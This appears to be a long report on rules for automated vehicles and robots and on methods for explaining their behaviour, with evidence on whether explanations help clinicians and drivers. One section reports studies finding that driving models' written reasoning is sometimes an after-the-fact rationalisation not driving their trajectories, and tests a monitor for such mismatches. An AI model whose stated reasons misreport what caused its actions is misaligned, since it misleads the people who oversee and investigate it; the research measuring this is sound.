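Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Inside Global Tech groups it with driver assistance, but it covers Level 3 systems, in which the driver can stop watching the road. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. A transition demand works as follows:

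1. The car issues the demand. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop safely if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure.

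The car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds, but a driver who was reading may still not understand the traffic by then.

The regulation also requires the car to check whether the driver is available. If the car has not detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. The car logs the time of each activation, transition demand and minimal risk manoeuvre, so an investigator can establish whether the person or the system was driving.

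### What the drafters left for later

Remote assistance is the largest gap in the new UN rules. In May 2026 the drafting group listed it among the subjects the first versions did not address, along with connectivity, signals to people outside the vehicle and a standard vocabulary for operational design domains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group also wants to revisit the provisions on deactivation, data storage, monitoring and the safety case. The group's successor is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to an agenda on the site.

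The UN texts require a fallback user to be inside the vehicle, whereas SAE International's J3016 allows a remote one. A company therefore cannot get a Level 3 system approved under Regulation No. 185 by promising that someone in a control room will take over. It can have remote staff advise a vehicle that handles its own failures, but the UN texts do not specify how many vehicles one person may assist, how quickly that person must respond or what happens if the connection drops.

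Under draft guidance on obeying the police, how an automated vehicle may respond to an officer's instruction depends on whether it has a fallback user. A Level 3 car can return control to that user. For a vehicle without one, the manufacturer may arrange remote intervention or let the officer drive.

National and EU laws have partly filled the gap, with different divisions of labour:

| Jurisdiction | Person outside the vehicle | What that person may do |
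|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Remote intervention operator | Request or confirm certain manoeuvres, but not drive |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and deactivate it |
| Switzerland | Operator | Supervise remotely, and perform or approve permitted interventions |
| California | Remote assistant | Give guidance while the system drives |
| California | Remote driver | Drive the vehicle remotely |

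### Germany and the United Kingdom

In 2021, Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, on condition that a natural person acts as technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle when necessary and contact the passengers if it has stopped in a safe state. The law does not require the supervisor to watch every vehicle continuously.

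The vehicle must also check the supervisor's instructions. If a manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a safe state. This seems sensible when the supervisor sees the road through a delayed or partial video feed, but it also means that the vehicle can overrule the supervisor. A hospital robot built this way would be hard to reconcile with an overseer's power under Article 14 to override the output, although the overseer could still stop the robot.

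The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, legally responsible for how a vehicle drives while an approved feature is on. For some vehicles, the Act also provides for a user-in-charge, a person who sits in position to take control but is not driving. This person is not guilty of offences such as speeding that arise from how the vehicle drove itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

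A user-in-charge can lose that protection if they don't take over in time after a transition demand. They must have enough time to prepare, and the vehicle must keep driving safely during that time, but the Act doesn't specify the number of seconds. The vehicle must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The possible loss of protection gives users a legal reason to stay ready, which may help when someone is distracted by a film but does little when someone has fainted.

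For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. The operator is an organisation, whereas German law requires an individual to act as supervisor. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the full authorisation scheme is not yet in operation.

### The United States

No federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving. Federal standards must be objective and measurable, which makes it hard to turn a safety case into one. Sidley describes the GTR as less prescriptive than the typical American standard, and the Alliance argues that NHTSA has no legal power to review safety cases before vehicles go on sale. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems.

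Existing federal standards can still block a design because parts of them assume a human driver. They require mirrors and a foot-operated brake, for example, so a vehicle without manual controls may need an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA approved one for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Federal law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, and they expire after two years at most unless NHTSA renews them. An exemption covers only the equipment standards named in it. It does not certify that the software drives safely, and the company still needs any permits that a state requires.

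States decide who may operate driverless vehicles. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and its deployment rules require a safety case. Its 2026 rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. The state dropped a proposal to require individual permits for assistants, but companies must still train them and keep records.

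California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials electronically order driverless vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The vehicles must also have a voice link so that a firefighter beside the car can speak to a remote human operator. These rules give control to people who don't own or ride in the vehicle, and unlike Article 14, they set a time limit.

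Texas long allowed driverless vehicles without a special state permit. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, now requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition if the automated system fails, and it must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Texas treats the automated system as the vehicle's operator, but generally sends traffic tickets to the owner or the authorised company.

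### Delivery robots on pavements

Pavement delivery robots are small and slow enough that lawmakers often regulate them more like pedestrians than cars. Texas lets them travel at up to 10 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. They must give way to pedestrians and have brakes. The business that runs them must carry insurance and put its contact details on each robot. A person must be able to monitor or control the robot, but the law does not require a safety case.

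Japan has allowed remotely operated delivery robots on pavements since April 2023. They can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, and can travel at up to 6 km/h. Each must have an emergency stop device, and the operator must notify the local public safety commission in advance. The size and speed limits restrict how much harm a robot can do, so the authorities need less proof that its software makes good decisions. The limits help less when a stationary robot blocks the way of a wheelchair user, who then depends on someone noticing and moving it.

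### Proof of performance or a supervising person

Vehicle law arguably requires proof of safe performance where medical law requires a supervising person. The UN rules for vehicles without a fallback user fit this description well, because they allow a manufacturer with a good enough safety case to leave the driver's seat empty or omit it.

The contrast is weaker elsewhere. A Level 3 car needs a person who is awake and ready to take over, Germany requires a technical supervisor even for vehicles that handle their own failures, and the UK will require a licensed operator when nobody on board is in charge. The rules for pavement robots in Texas and Japan rely more on human control and physical limits than on a documented case for the software. Medical law also requires proof. EU device law requires clinical evidence, and the FDA judges safety and effectiveness without imposing a general duty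 of human oversight.

The claim is therefore too broad, but the UN vehicle rules and Article 14 do differ in a narrower way. Under the UN rules, sufficient proof can remove the need for a person in the vehicle. Article 14 still requires the maker of a high-risk surgical robot to design it so that people can oversee it, although good performance may justify lighter oversight.

Vehicles and surgical robots must also meet different standards. A vehicle must match a competent and careful driver, though this is hard to measure, while a surgical robot on the American 510(k) route must be substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA sets a general requirement that a robot match a competent surgeon. Regulators have had little need for such a requirement because a surgeon is in charge of every operation, but they would need something like it before approving a robot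 to operate unsupervised.

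## What it means to explain a robot's behaviour, and how it is done

Explaining a robot's behaviour means finding out what caused it and putting the answer in terms the person asking can use. Recordings of a crash do not necessarily show why a learned policy acted as it did. Engineers have several methods of explanation, but some are better than others at finding the real cause, and only a few work quickly enough to help while the robot is still moving.

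### Explainability and related terms

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have defined most of the vocabulary. In a technical specification on explainable AI, ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They distinguish this property from transparency, which means disclosing general information such as performance, limitations and data sources. Another ISO/IEC standard (2025) classifies the information that a maker might disclose for transparency.

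A model has intrinsic interpretability if a person can read its decision process in its structure or content. A short list of braking rules qualifies, but a large neural network does not, even if the maker publishes every parameter. Traceability concerns records. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft European standard on AI logs, requires logging that lets people connect related events where necessary to manage risk.

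The delivery robot that stopped for a swinging curtain could have any of these properties without the others. Its maker is transparent if it warns in the manual that the robot sometimes mistakes fabric for people. The stop is traceable if the log links it to the camera frame that triggered it. The software is interpretable if an engineer can read the braking rule. The robot is explainable to the nurse in the doorway only if she can find out that the curtain made it stop.

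The assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (2023)* uses these words differently, treating transparency as an umbrella term that covers traceability, reproducibility and explainability. The choice of word can matter in law. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI Act's term, "transparency", can be read technically, as a property of the system that a maker measures, whereas explainability depends on whether a person understands. On the technical reading, a maker could supply complete documents to a surgeon who still cannot tell why the robot stopped.

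ISO/IEC also distinguish a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose a taxi brakes because of a radar reflection, but its screen shows a message about a nearby pedestrian. The message is a justification and counts as an explanation under the specification, but it is not faithful. A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. According to the technology trade association ITI (2022), explaining a decision means answering the question "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one.

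### One sudden stop, several explanations

Whether a system is explainable depends on who is asking and in what context, according to a 2021 definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, quoted on the software quality site arc42. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard at night on a street that looks empty to its passenger, and a van hits it from behind. The taxi's radar had picked up a strong reflection from a steel plate covering roadworks, and its camera software had misclassified a shadow beside the plate as a person.

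Suppose a bone-milling robot stops halfway through a knee replacement because its tracking system has detected movement. The surgeon needs to know whether the leg moved or a tracking marker came loose, since the two problems need different remedies.

| Who asks | When | About the taxi | About the milling robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger or patient | Passenger at once; patient after waking | Am I safe, and will the journey continue? | Did the stop affect my operation? |
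| Remote assistant or surgeon | Within seconds | Where is the suspected obstacle, and what does the taxi propose to do next? | Did the leg or the marker move, and can milling resume? |
| Engineer | Days later | Which inputs raised the braking score, and do other taxis stop at steel plates? | Was the movement threshold too sensitive? |
| Investigator | Weeks or months later | What happened in what order, and which software version was running? | What did the robot record, and what did the staff do? |

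Investigators may also need to know about decisions developers made long before the crash. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems (2022)* gives the example of robotaxis that repeatedly fail to yield to a human operator in certain places. Investigators might need to ask why developers included or modified certain training data, which an explanation of a single journey would not cover.

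The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) suggests that transparency matters for handovers in partly automated vehicles but may not be safety-critical at Level 5, where it mostly serves trust and comfort. That seems right for passengers but is less convincing for remote assistants, who might approve a manoeuvre that sends the vehicle into a person.

Explanations also have to balance ease of understanding against completeness. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, observe that a complete explanation would be a full report of the system's behaviour. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for end users can be less faithful to the system's inner workings if that makes it easier to understand. A simplified message does the passenger little harm, but the remote assistant could make a dangerous decision if the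 message names the wrong obstacle.

The IEEE 7001 standard sets measurable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems (2023)*. An assessor can therefore rate a robot taxi's transparency as high for investigators and low for passengers.

### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

The basic test of an explanation is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and run the software again. If a driverless taxi is thought to have braked for a pedestrian, an engineer can erase the pedestrian from the recorded images. If the software still brakes, the pedestrian was not a necessary cause.

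A weaker test, which ISO/IEC call behavioural accuracy, is how well the system's decisions match those an explanation would lead someone to expect. A person who believes the taxi brakes at roadworks may predict its stops quite well, although the software is responding to steel. The prediction will fail at the first roadworks without a steel plate.

Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 publications on systems that explain themselves. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, and the field had no standard way to evaluate them. The tests below are therefore the ones researchers tend to use, and regulators do not yet have an agreed procedure to cite.

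### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In the occlusion method, a program runs the network on the full image and records the braking score, s. It then covers each small patch in turn, runs the network again and colours the patch according to how far the score falls. A faster method uses a single backward pass through the network to calculate, for each pixel, how much s would change if the pixel's brightness x<sub>i</sub> changed very slightly, written |∂s/∂x<sub>i</sub>|.

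For the taxi, a bright patch over the steel plate would direct the engineer to the right part of the image, but would not show whether the network had classified the plate as a person, debris or a hole. In surgery, a heat map might show that a network meant to recognise a bile duct responds mainly to the instrument that is usually beside it.

To test a heat map, engineers cover the parts of the image it marks brightest with grey squares and check that the network's score falls more than when they cover random parts. They can also replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows edges in the image rather than anything the network learned. Some popular methods have failed this test. Covering parts of the image can also mislead, because the network may react to the grey square itself, which is unlike anything in its training data.

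### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game, and here the taxi's sensors take the place of the players.

Suppose the taxi's braking score is 0.1 with no sensor inputs, 0.4 with radar only, 0.3 with camera only and 0.9 with both. The calculation adds the sensors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

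| Order | Radar adds | Camera adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, then camera | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Camera, then radar | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Radar therefore gets 0.45 of the credit and the camera 0.35. Together they account for 0.8, which is exactly the difference between the score with both sensors and the score with neither. For n inputs, the general formula is:

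φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the credit for input i, S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the score a set produces.

The two credits don't show how much the sensors depended on each other. Radar alone raises the score by 0.3 and the camera alone by 0.2. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. If the taxi brakes hard at any score above 0.7, neither sensor alone could have caused the stop. An engineer who saw only that radar had the larger share might adjust the radar and overlook the misread shadow.

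The result also depends on what the engineer substitutes for the radar data when calculating the score without radar. If the substitutes are zeros, the software may process them the same way as a clear road. Average readings can create combinations of inputs that never occur in traffic. The engineer can repeat the calculation with different substitutes to see whether the ranking of inputs stays the same. The engineer can also remove the inputs with the most credit and check that the score falls further than when other inputs are removed. The exact calculation is impractical with many inputs, so programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations, which adds error.

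### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program searches for the input closest to the real one that makes the software choose differently. Removing the radar reflection lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the taxi would not have braked hard without the steel plate. Removing the camera's input lowers the score to 0.4, so the taxi would not have braked hard without the misread shadow either. Both explanations are true, but the first is more useful to the road crew, who can cover the plate, and the second to the engineer who maintains the camera software.

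Counterfactuals help identify which visible objects affect a robot's behaviour. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car driving through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light is an active cause, because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is dormant and would matter only after stepping out. The parked car is a distractor. To build their test, the researchers had a general-purpose AI model draft 3,189 causal diagrams, 46% of which human reviewers had to correct. Most corrections changed an object's causal status, often from cause to distractor. An AI-written account of what mattered in a scene therefore needs checking.

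Engineers can easily verify a counterfactual by running the software on the changed input, but that input must also be realistic. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues erased vehicles and other objects from driving footage with a tool that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. Without such care, a search for counterfactuals can produce a tiny pattern of pixel changes that flips the decision but means nothing to a person. In surgery, engineers can rerun the software on altered recordings, but they cannot observe how the patient's tissue would have responded to a different cut.

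### Models built from readable concepts

Some models have an explanation built into their structure. In a concept bottleneck model, one network converts images into named quantities, called concepts, such as "person ahead: 0.6" or "distance: 12 metres". A simple formula then calculates a braking score from those concepts alone. A surgical version might use "bleeding visible" or "instrument touching duct". An engineer can see which concept was wrong, correct it by hand and check that the decision changes as the formula predicts.

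These models fail when the list of concepts is incomplete. If the list has no entry for steel plates, the software must describe a plate as something else. Leakage is a subtler failure. During training, the number labelled "person ahead" comes to carry other information that helps to predict braking, so the label no longer describes what the number measures. Engineers can look for leakage by comparing the concept values with human labels and testing whether the values reveal information they should not contain.

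### Displays of intended motion

A robot can also show what it is about to do. A self-driving taxi can use a screen to show its planned path and what it has detected, a delivery robot can project an arrow onto the floor, and a milling robot can outline the next cut on a scan. This gives people a chance to object before the movement starts.

Such a display usually shows what the robot will do but not why. It can be tested by comparing the displayed plan with the movement that follows, including the delay between them. The display misleads if the robot replans and the screen updates late. It can also mislead if the objects on the screen come from different software than the planner uses, because the passenger may see a clear road while the planner is responding to an obstacle.

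### Event logs

A log records inputs, outputs, errors and human interventions, and when each occurred. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC, due for publication in June 2027, lists events that may trigger an entry, including software errors, inputs outside the system's intended domain and manual interventions.

The taxi's log might show a radar reflection, a camera detection 60 milliseconds later and a brake command 50 milliseconds after that. If the two sensors' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, the investigator may get the order of events wrong. The draft therefore requires timestamps accurate enough for the type of event.

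A log shows the order of events, which doesn't necessarily show what caused them. It may be most useful for supporting the other methods. If the maker has kept the inputs and the exact software version, engineers can replay the stop, erase the shadow or calculate Shapley values as often as they like. Vehicle law already requires some of these recordings. To test a log, engineers can check whether a replay reproduces the original decision.

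Logs are inadequate when they omit something that later matters. The draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to record until the system is running, and that logging uses resources and can slow the system down.

### Reasoning text from driving and surgical models

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, generate reasons in ordinary language. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, generates text about the scene and then produces a trajectory, a series of future positions for the car. For example, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 generates a short statement of a manoeuvre and its cause, such as slowing down for a red light, and then a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

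The text is easy to read, but it may have little connection to the trajectory. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought (2026)*, some models produce both from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text. In those models, the text may be an after-the-fact rationalisation of the action.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models whose trajectories do take the text, or the model's internal representation of it, as an input. They kept the images fixed, edited the text and measured how far the trajectory moved. Because any change of wording might have some effect, they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused:

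Δ = D(a<sub>edited</sub>, a<sub>original</sub>) − D(a<sub>paraphrased</sub>, a<sub>original</sub>)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. For scale, the researchers compared Δ with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether the car went in the direction, left or right, that its unedited text named.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text (blanked cameras = 100%) | Effect of rewriting the stated decision (same scale) | Trajectory went in the stated direction |
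|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 cases |
| ORION | 7% | None detectable | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 cases |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 cases |

(The first two rows come from one set of driving scenes and the last two from another.)

AutoVLA's text usually matches its trajectory, yet changing the decision in the text affects the trajectory less than deleting the text does. The most likely explanation is that the images drive both the text and the trajectory. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make the general point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Text that faithfully reports the cause of an action must be consistent with that action, but a model can also produce consistent text while computing the action in some other way.

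The results for Alpamayo 1.5 are harder to interpret. Its trajectories respond most to edited decisions but go in the stated direction less than half the time. Both figures may make the model look worse than it is. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so a text edit that correctly turns a small nudge right into a small nudge left would still score low by comparison. The direction test also used only the side on which the trajectory ended, and on a bend, a car can move left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it started.

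In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took lanes into account when they examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. They first judged the text without looking at the trajectory, and rejected 50 outputs. In 43 of these, the text misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. The trajectory matched the text in 74 of the other 100, so just under half of all the outputs had sound text and a matching trajectory. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the proportion on ordinary journeys could be quite different.

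Other tests of the same model gave conflicting results. Using the VLADriveBench benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that the text influences Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's, which fits the results of Manalu and colleagues fairly well. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory text left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged, but they tested only one scene. Overall, the text seems to influence Alpamayo 1.5 somewhat and ORION little. Neither model's text is reliable enough for a crash investigator to accept as the explanation for a stop.

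Models that drive better do not necessarily give better explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse, although this finding relies on one annotator's judgement. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between trajectory error and accuracy on questions about causes. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

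Even when text is unfaithful, its mismatch with the car's trajectory can serve as a warning. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted sound text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. Their best automatic monitor, which compares the text with the car's position in its lane, flagged most of the unsafe mismatches, but it often raised false alarms and cannot catch a dangerous trajectory that matches its text.

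Developers can also train models to produce more faithful text. Foutter and colleagues built a program that scores whether the text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the action fits the text. They then rewarded a driving model for high scores. In artificially altered scenes with rare hazards, the trained model responded to changes 1.6 times as much as a leading alternative. This result is encouraging, but the score measures consistency, which AutoVLA shows is not enough.

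In SRT-H, a surgical system that operated on pig gallbladders, one network writes a short instruction, such as which instrument should grasp the tissue, and a second network turns the instruction and the camera images into movements. A surgeon can read and correct the instruction. Because the second network is designed to follow the instruction, the text has a clearer role in the action than in ORION. The instruction describes the next step but does not explain why it was chosen. Researchers can test its faithfulness by changing it and checking whether the instruments follow the new instruction.

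### Which methods are fast enough to help

An explanation takes time to compute and time to read. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in roughly two seconds of hard braking, but a passenger needs about three seconds to read a twelve-word sentence. Even if an explanation of that length appeared instantly during an emergency stop, the passenger would finish reading it only after the car had stopped.

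Computing times vary much more. If one run of a network takes 20 milliseconds, an occlusion heat map with 196 patches would take about four seconds. Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs need about a million runs, which would take nearly six hours.

| Method | During a manoeuvre | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | The single-pass kind is fast enough to compute but hard to read on the move | Finding which part of an image mattered |
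| Shapley values | Only with very few inputs or rough estimates | Comparing the influence of sensors |
| Counterfactuals | Rarely, because the search needs many runs | Testing suspected causes |
| Readable concepts | Yes, because the model calculates them on the way to its decision | Finding which concept was wrong |
| Intended motion | Yes, especially if it appears before the movement starts | Comparing the plan with the movement |
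| Event logs | Automatic monitors can use them; people seldom can | Reconstructing and replaying events |
| Reasoning text | Short text may help with slow decisions | Useful only with tests of its faithfulness |

Long reasoning text is too slow for real-time driving, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. A remote assistant helping a stationary taxi has more time and could use a marked image with a short explanation, if both are accurate. Researchers have to run experiments on users to find out whether such help improves people's decisions.

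Surgery often allows more time for an explanation. A surgeon can study a milling robot's plan before the first cut. If the robot can pause safely, even an explanation that takes a minute to produce may help the surgeon decide whether to continue. But if the patient is bleeding, the surgeon may have to take over before any explanation is ready.

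## Whether explanations improve decisions, safety and trust

Even a timely, accurate explanation can fail to help. Reading the reasons for a robot's mistaken plan might help a surgeon notice the mistake, or might make the plan more convincing. Researchers have tested how explanations affect clinicians, drivers and passengers, but mostly with diagnostic software and simulated cars rather than working robots.

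Experiments on explanations measure three outcomes. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Correct reliance is whether people follow the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Safety covers injuries, crashes and, in a simulator, driving errors. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or worse.

Correct reliance can be expressed as a number:

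D = P(follow | advice right) − P(follow | advice wrong)

Here P is the proportion of cases in which people follow the advice. Suppose a urologist approves 80% of a biopsy robot's good needle plans and 40% of its bad ones, so D is 40 percentage points. If explanations raise those figures to 90% and 50%, D stays the same, and the urologist trusts the robot more but is no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

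An experiment must include some wrong advice to test whether explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explained advice made participants more accurate, but all the advice they received was correct, so anything that persuaded them to agree would have raised their scores.

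### Clinicians given wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include wrong AI advice, in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In two cases without AI, they were right 73% of the time. In six other cases they saw an AI model's prediction, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of these. About half the participants also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

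| Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased AI, explanations recovered only about two points of the lost accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

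The explanations contained the information clinicians needed to reject the advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians apparently did not notice this or did not see what it implied about the prediction.

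Heat maps have also added little when the AI was mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only to 88.5% with the heat map, which was not a significant improvement. The experiment was one of only eight studies, about 16% of the total, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

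### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations have done better in one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 published cases to diagnose. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

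Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group shown the ranked list (3.2 to 16.3).

However, GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases in that format, compared with 75% with the plain diagnosis and 65% with its first choice in the ranked list, so some radiologists received better advice than others. The step-by-step group kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, although this also excluded the cases in which the choice of format mattered most.

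Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Their data on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's only partly support this:

| Format | Matched a correct AI diagnosis | Matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

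(Ranges show the results for cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one.)

Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but no more often than with the plain diagnosis. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures for wrong advice are uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and those cases partly differed between formats.

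The language model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made radiologists agree with it more often would tend to improve their results, whether or not the explanation was faithful. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the ranked list might do less harm with a more accurate model. The radiologists rated the AI's help about equally useful in all three formats, so their ratings would not have shown which format worked best.

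### What clinicians say about trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed research published up to March 2023. Of the 778 articles screened, only ten tested the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. In five studies explanations increased trust, in three they made no clear difference, and in two they could either raise or lower it.

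The five positive studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The largest, a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. This association between two opinions does not show that adding an explanation would change anyone's behaviour.

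Two of the ten studies show why trust and reliance need separate measurements. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 doctors X-rays with or without annotations that marked the relevant area. The annotations made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but did not significantly help radiologists, and neither group became more confident in its diagnoses. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 practitioners who used software to check chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the software's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

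None of the studies in the review tried to establish how much trust was appropriate. Some later work also does not distinguish between increasing trust and making it appropriate. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (2025) recommends explainable models as a way to foster trust, but more trust is beneficial only if the models are reliable enough to justify it.

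### Drivers who hear what the car is doing

The best-known driving experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), concerns a car that a person still drives. It put 64 students in a simulator with automatic emergency braking. About a second before the car braked, one group heard a spoken "how" message ("Car is braking"), another heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

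Koo and colleagues found that drivers who heard why the car was braking accepted the system more. The researchers also recorded six measures of safe driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. Drivers who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", ran over the edge 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that the "how" message encouraged drivers to leave the steering to the car as well.

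This is weak evidence that explanations make driving safer. The reported statistics imply a p-value of about 0.011 for the road-edge result, and a standard correction for testing six measures would raise it to about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also reports that drivers who heard both messages felt worse, but under the scoring method it describes, the printed averages indicate that they felt better.

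*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the timing of explanations matters. Its 32 participants each took four trips in a simulated car that drove itself. On one trip the car explained nothing. On another it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On the remaining trip it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

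Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. However, average trust across the trips with earlier and later explanations was no higher than on the trip without explanations. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between trips. Asking for permission did not raise trust above the level for advance explanations, and participants considered the car less intelligent when it asked.

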